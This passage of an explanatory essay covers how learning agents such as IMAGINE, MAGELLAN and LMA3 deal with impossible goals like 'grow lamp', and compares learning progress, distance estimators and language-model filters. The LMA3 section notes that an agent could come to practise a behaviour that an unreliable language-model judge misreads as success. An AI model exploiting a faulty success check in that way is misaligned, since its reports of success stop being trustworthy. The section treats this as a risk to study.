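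If several reward functions pass these tests, they interpret "grow lamp" the same way, but their agreement does not make the goal achievable. The proposal could therefore help an agent discard "grow blue red thing", but "grow lamp" would probably remain on its list. Functions with the same design and training data could also agree on a wrong interpretation.

### From patterns of behaviour to diagnoses

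The table assumes that every scene contains a supply, and that the agent has never practised growing furniture except where the table mentions practice.

| What the observer finds | Likely diagnosis | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| The agent takes supplies to the lamp under "grow lamp" and to the lion under "grow lion", and does the same with other furniture | Meaningful overgeneralisation of "supplies make things grow" | Whether separately trained agents do the same |
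| Under any "grow" goal, it takes supplies to a random object | It has extended the verb but ignores the noun | The attention vector for the noun |
| It takes supplies to the lamp equally often under every goal | Habit or accidental contact | How often a randomly moving hand does the same |
| It heads for the supply or the lamp but often drops what it carries, with lions too | Lack of skill | The rate of success at each stage |
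| It grows lions reliably but moves aimlessly under "grow lamp" | It has not extended the rule to lamps, or the phrase disrupts the policy | The reward function, with an edited scene |
| It takes supplies to red lamps but not to blue ones | A rule about colour that its training did not support, or chance | More colours, objects and agents |
| It takes supplies to the lamp, and the reward function returns 1 on contact | The reward function has learned the wrong goal | Whether the same happens with animals |
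| The reward function recognises an enlarged lamp, but the agent leaves the supplies alone | The reward function has extended the category and the policy has not | The policy's attention vector |
| After practice, it stops taking supplies to lamps but still takes them to lions | An overgeneralisation that the agent has corrected | Furniture that it has not practised with |
| After practice, it stops taking supplies to anything | Loss of the skill | Whether more practice with lions restores it |

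## How does an agent learn where a rule stops, and does overgeneralising help it on the way?

IMAGINE's agents learned to water plants because water earned them a reward and food did not. Nothing earns a reward for "grow lamp", so they never get a success to compare with their failures.

The agent can't learn where the rule stops from what the social partner leaves unsaid, either. The partner never says that a lamp has grown, because lamps don't grow, but it also never says that a cactus has grown, because the researchers held those descriptions out.

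A run of failures is also weak evidence that a goal is impossible. If an agent succeeds with probability p on each attempt, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n, which is about 5% when p is 3/n. After 100 failures, the agent can rule out success rates above roughly 3%. A beginner's success rate on a difficult goal may be far lower than that, so the agent can't tell from these failures whether the goal is impossible or it just hasn't learned to reach it yet.

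IMAGINE's agents have a critic, and its estimate of future reward for "grow lamp" should fall towards zero. But the agents don't use this estimate to choose their goals, so they keep trying to grow lamps.

### What impossible goals cost IMAGINE

Colas and colleagues describe each way of inventing goals with two numbers:

coverage = held-out goals that the agent invents / all held-out goals

precision = achievable goals that the agent invents / all goals that it invents

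Word swapping invents 56 of the 64 held-out goals, a coverage of 87.5%, and its precision is 41%. The researchers compared word swapping with four alternatives:

| How the agent invents goals | Coverage | Precision | Success on held-out goals, compared with inventing none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word swapping | 87.5% | 41% | higher |
| Word swapping, with half of the phrases discarded | 44% | 41% | higher |
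| Word swapping, plus one random phrase for each unachievable one | 87.5% | about 26% | no significant difference |
| An oracle that invents only the held-out goals | 100% | 100% | higher, and similar to word swapping |
| Random phrases only | near 0 | near 0 | no significant difference |

Half coverage was enough for a gain because practice on some plants also helped with the others. The additional random phrases removed the gain, or at least made it too small to detect with ten agents. Agents that invented random phrases also achieved fewer of their *training* goals than agents that invented nothing.

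Lost practice time, the obvious explanation, doesn't fit the results very well. Agents spend half of all their attempts on invented goals. The share of all attempts spent on achievable invented goals is about 21% with word swapping, 13% with the random phrases and 50% with the oracle. If time were all that mattered, the oracle's agents should have done much better than those that swapped words, unless 21% was already enough.

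Random phrases may also do harm during hindsight replay. If the reward function returns 1 for a meaningless phrase, the policy learns from a false reward. Replacing the random phrases with more goals like "grow lamp" would show whether the number of useless goals matters or only their kind.

Extending "grow" from animals to plants clearly helped, since most of the gain on held-out goals came from plants. There is no sign that extending it to furniture helped. The oracle's agents, which never practised growing furniture, did about as well on the held-out goals as agents that practised it.

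But the oracle works only because the researchers specified which goals are achievable. An agent that swaps words can't invent "grow cactus" without also inventing "grow lamp", so it has to fail at growing lamps in order to learn about cacti. At a precision of 41%, IMAGINE's agents could tolerate these failures.

Trying actions on furniture would be more useful if furniture sometimes responded. An agent that had ruled out lamps in advance would never discover that one lights up when given a battery.

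### A world made mostly of impossible goals

Colas and colleagues suggested that agents could choose goals by learning progress, the improvement in their own success rate. Gaven and colleagues later built such a method, MAGELLAN, and tested it in Little-Zoo, their text version of Playground. The agent is Flan-T5, a small language model with 248 million parameters. It reads an instruction and a list of the objects in the scene, then chooses among eight actions, such as going to an object, grasping it or releasing it on another object.

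Growing things works differently from Playground, because each kind of living thing depends on the one before:

| Goal family | What the agent has to do | Fewest actions | Share of practice goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp an object | go to it and grasp it | 2 | 16% |
| Grow a plant | bring water to the seed | 4 | 3.2% |
| Grow a herbivore | grow a plant and bring it to the animal | 7 | 0.7% |
| Grow a carnivore | grow a plant, use it to grow a herbivore, and bring the herbivore to the carnivore | 10 | 0.1% |
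| Impossible | nothing works | none | 80% |

A goal may be impossible because it names an object that isn't in the scene, or because the object can't grow, as with a desk. The scene may also lack something the agent needs for an earlier step. For example, the agent can't achieve "Grow coyote" in a scene with water, a baby coyote, a baby elephant and a baby cow. It would first have to grow the elephant or the cow, and it can't do that without a plant.

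The complete set has about 19.5 million combinations of instruction and scene, and 92% of them are impossible. Gaven and colleagues lowered the impossible share to 80% because random exploration would otherwise have taken too long to find goals worth practising. Even so, only about 30 of the 25,000 goals in their main experiment involve growing a carnivore.

A beginner has almost no chance of growing a carnivore by luck. If it chose among eight actions with equal probability, it would make the ten right choices in a row about once in a billion (8¹⁰) attempts. So at first it can't tell from its own attempts that a lion can grow and a desk can't.

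Little-Zoo differs from IMAGINE's setup in two ways. The agent gets its success signal from the environment, so there is no learned reward function that could be wrong. The agent can also release an object only where it would have an effect, so it can't try water on a desk. Little-Zoo is a good test of whether an agent stops practising impossible goals, but it has no equivalent of watering the lamp.

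### Estimating competence and progress

MAGELLAN trains a second copy of the language model to predict whether the agent will succeed. This competence estimator reads the same text as the agent and outputs a probability of success, C(g), for the goal g. It learns from up to 5,000 recent attempts by reducing the binary cross-entropy:

loss = −[ r log C(g) + (1 − r) log(1 − C(g)) ]

Here r is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. If the estimator predicts a 0.9 probability of success, the loss is 0.11 when the agent succeeds and 2.3 when it fails, so confident mistakes change the estimator most.

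The language model represents similar goals in similar ways, so each outcome also changes the estimates for goals the agent hasn't tried. For example, failing to grow a desk can lower the estimate for growing a bed.

Ideally, the agent would practise the goals on which it is about to improve most. It can't know this in advance, so it uses recent change as a guide:

ALP(g) = | C_now(g) − C_past(g) |

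ALP stands for absolute learning progress, and C_past is the prediction of an older, saved version of the estimator. Because ALP is an absolute value, a falling success rate counts too, so the agent returns to skills it is forgetting. It chooses goals in proportion to their ALP, except for a share it picks at random, which falls from 100% to 20%.

With invented numbers for five goals, all but the last achievable, the calculation looks like this:

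| Goal | C_past | C_now | ALP | Share of non-random practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grasp desk | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 | 0% |
| grow carrot | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 83% |
| grow cow | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 17% |
| grow lion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| grow desk | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The agent leaves the desk alone without ever deciding that desks can't grow. It simply stops choosing a goal on which nothing changes.

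### Did it work?

Gaven and colleagues trained agents for 500,000 attempts, with eight runs per method. MAGELLAN was the only method whose agents reached at least 90% success in all four achievable families without help from the researchers. Agents that tracked their progress separately for each goal never mastered carnivores, because they learned nothing about the next goal from success with the last.

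One method learned faster than MAGELLAN. It tracked progress for each family of goals, and the researchers had told it which goals belonged to which family and which were impossible. The difference in speed gives a rough idea of how much it helps to know in advance where a rule stops.

The researchers also tested how well each method predicted success on goals the agent had never practised. The average error was 0.11 for MAGELLAN, 0.09 for the method that used the researchers' goal families and 0.53 for the method that tracked each goal separately, which assumes a success rate of zero for any new goal. MAGELLAN's error was only 0.01 for grasping but 0.30 for carnivores, where it tended to overestimate the agents' success, an overgeneralisation about the agents' own ability.

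MAGELLAN may also have learned why goals are impossible. When the researchers plotted its internal representations, many of the impossible goals clustered by what was missing, such as water or a plant. Memorising failures alone would not explain why an ungrowable carrot appeared next to an ungrowable lion. Still, the plot doesn't show whether the estimator uses this grouping, and the language model had already learned a good deal about plants and animals from its training text. IMAGINE's agents start with no such knowledge.

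### When zero progress misleads

Progress is zero on goals the agent has mastered, on impossible goals, and on achievable goals that it hasn't begun to learn. The signal works well while the agent is improving on at least one goal, but gives no direction when it isn't improving on any.

After 50,000 attempts in one run, when the agent had mastered grasping and growing plants, the researchers replaced all the goals with unseen ones and compared the methods from that point. MAGELLAN had no useful signal to start from, and the method that used the researchers' goal families was faster at finding new skills to learn. When that method explores at random, it picks one of five families, so it tries a carnivore one time in five, compared with one time in a thousand for an agent that picks a random goal.

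The result differed when the researchers replaced the goals while an agent was still learning about carnivores. MAGELLAN treated the new carnivore goals as similar to the old ones, so the agent kept practising and did as well as with the method that was given the researchers' goal families.

Learning progress can also favour impossible goals for a while. At the start of training, the estimator gives every goal a probability of about 0.5. The probability for "grow desk" has to fall to 0, and because ALP ignores the direction of change, the fall counts as progress. The effect is probably brief, and the agent still chooses most of its goals at random at that stage.

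A more serious risk is that the agent gives up on something it could learn. At the end of one run, the estimator had classed a few achievable carnivore goals as impossible. In a variant where the agent and the estimator shared their trained weights, the agents never mastered the carnivore goals, and the estimator classed them as impossible.

Such a mistake tends to persist, because the agent rarely practises a goal it has given up on and so rarely gets the success that would correct it. Only goals chosen at random can provide that practice. If random choices make up 20% of attempts and carnivores make up 0.1% of goals, the agent tries to grow a carnivore by chance in about one attempt in 5,000, or 100 times over all of training.

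### Learning to reject a target

Many agents that plan use a model to generate targets, which are situations to aim for next, but the model sometimes generates targets that the agent can't reach. In *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2024) added a network that estimates how far away each target is, so that the agent can reject those out of reach.

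The test used a small grid world where an agent has to collect a sword and a shield before fighting a monster, and can't drop either of them. Some targets are permanently infeasible because they don't exist in this world, such as a grid without an agent. Others are temporarily infeasible. For example, once the agent has picked up the sword, it can't go back to not having it. A fully grown lamp would be permanently infeasible, while a grown lion in a scene without water is closer to the temporary kind.

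The network learns D(s, g), the number of steps the agent needs to get from situation s to target g. After each step, which leads to a new situation s′, it makes this update:

D(s, g) ← 1 + D(s′, g)

The distance D(s′, g) from state s′ to target g is 0 if the agent has reached the target, and infinite if the attempt has ended without reaching it. For a target three steps away, the estimates settle at 3, 2 and 1 along the route. For an unreachable target, no estimate is ever fixed at 0, so each one keeps rising to one more than the estimate for the next step. The network sorts distances into 16 bins, and unreachable targets end up in the last bin, which holds everything too far away to count.

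An agent can learn in this way from a goal that never yields a reward. Another reward of 0 gives the policy no information, but every step slightly raises a network's estimate of distance.

If the network learned only from hindsight replay of outcomes the agent had reached, it would never encounter an infeasible target and could learn to treat every target as reachable. Zhao and colleagues therefore took half of the training targets from the same attempt, a quarter from other attempts at the same task and a quarter from the model that proposes targets.

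In one of their experiments, about 3% of the proposed targets were permanently infeasible and 5% temporarily so. With the new network, the agent made fewer plans with such targets and did better on new levels, including harder ones. Other planning agents showed similar improvements. The network also gave better distance estimates for distant but reachable targets. This matters because an agent that wrongly rejects a reachable target may choose a riskier one instead.

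The method doesn't fully solve the problem of the lamp. D estimates how long the current policy would take to reach a target, so a target the agent hasn't yet learned to reach can also look infeasible. That is sensible when the agent has to act now, but an agent that used D to choose what to practise could reject goals it needs to work on. The experiments also used worlds small enough for the researchers to calculate which targets were reachable.

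### Borrowing common sense from a language model

People know without trying that watering a lamp won't make it grow, and a language model might give an agent the same knowledge. In *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models*, Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT to invent goals for LMA3, an agent in a text-based kitchen. They point out that IMAGINE's word swapping would produce goals like "open the parsley" there.

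ChatGPT received an account of the agent's previous attempt and a list of up to 60 goals the agent had already achieved. It then proposed a larger goal that combined two to four goals from the list. Building on achieved goals should keep precision high, but the larger goals had little variety because nearly all were recipes.

ChatGPT also decided whether the agent had achieved each goal. The researchers checked 100 attempts by hand and found that ChatGPT had misjudged 9% of the failures and 9% of the successes. Only 44 of the attempts were failures, so the error rate for failures is based on about four mistakes.

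With a 9% error rate, the probability of at least one false success in 30 different attempts at the same impossible goal is 1 − 0.91³⁰, or about 94%. LMA3 stores the actions that led to a success and replaces them only if it finds a shorter sequence. After one false success, it would count the impossible goal as mastered and might never correct the mistake.

Learning progress offers some protection against false reports of success. If the judge wrongly reports success in a steady 9% of attempts, the competence estimate settles at 0.09 and progress returns to zero. But if the agent discovers a behaviour that the judge often misclassifies as success, the estimate rises and the agent will practise that behaviour.

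It is also unclear how well language models separate the impossible from the unusual. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, compared the probabilities that 35 models gave to pairs of sentences differing only in the last word. In one pair, a car gets a parking ticket from an explorer, which is unusual but possible, or from a brake, which is impossible. When only the impossible sentence's last word fitted the topic, as in this example, every model gave that sentence the higher probability at least half of the time.

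The models did better when the possible event was also typical, such as a doctor discovering a cure. But their accuracy fell here too when the impossible alternative was a related word like "medication" rather than an unrelated one like "stamp". They seem to rely partly on which words often appear together. The phrase "grow lamp" could mislead such a model because it pairs the two words, even though it refers to a lamp that gardeners use to raise seedlings.

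Larger models often did worse than smaller ones in the hardest comparison, so size alone seems unlikely to solve the problem. However, Michaelov and colleagues deliberately tested models that hadn't been trained to follow instructions, including Llama 3 and Gemma 2, which are now several generations old. A newer model that can reason before it answers may do much better when someone asks it directly whether a brake can issue a parking ticket. All of the impossible sentences also had the same fault, an object doing something only a living thing can do.

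A sentence's probability is a poor measure of whether the event it describes is possible, because a sentence can be improbable for several reasons. To help separate these reasons, Hu and colleagues included ungrammatical sentences as a baseline when they tested language models on their own set of improbable, impossible and inconceivable events. A filter for invented goals would need a similar check, or it might reject an achievable goal because of its wording.

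### False attempts and false refusals

A filter can let an impossible goal through, which leads to a false attempt, or reject an achievable one, which is a false refusal. False attempts lower precision, and false refusals lower coverage.

Suppose a filter wrongly accepts 10% of impossible goals and wrongly rejects 10% of achievable ones. Of Little-Zoo's 25,000 goals, it lets through 2,000 of the 20,000 impossible ones and 4,500 of the 5,000 achievable ones. Precision rises from 20% to 69%, and coverage of the achievable goals is 90%. But if the 500 achievable goals it rejects include all 30 or so carnivore goals, the agent loses a whole skill even though coverage is still 90%.

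IMAGINE's results suggest that wrongly rejecting goals did less harm in Playground than accepting useless ones. Discarding half of the invented goals still left a clear gain, while adding useless goals removed it. This depends on the rejected goals being similar to some of those that remain. An agent that never practises with roses can learn what it needs from cacti, but no other goal in Little-Zoo lets an agent practise the last steps of growing a carnivore.

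Both rates also matter for machines that take instructions from people. Robots that learn by imitation usually have no separate way to refuse, and one turned on the stove when its instruction was empty. But a test that counted only false attempts would give a perfect score to a robot that never moved. A fair test would pair each impossible instruction with an achievable one in nearly the same scene, such as "put the mug on the plate" with and without a mug on the table.
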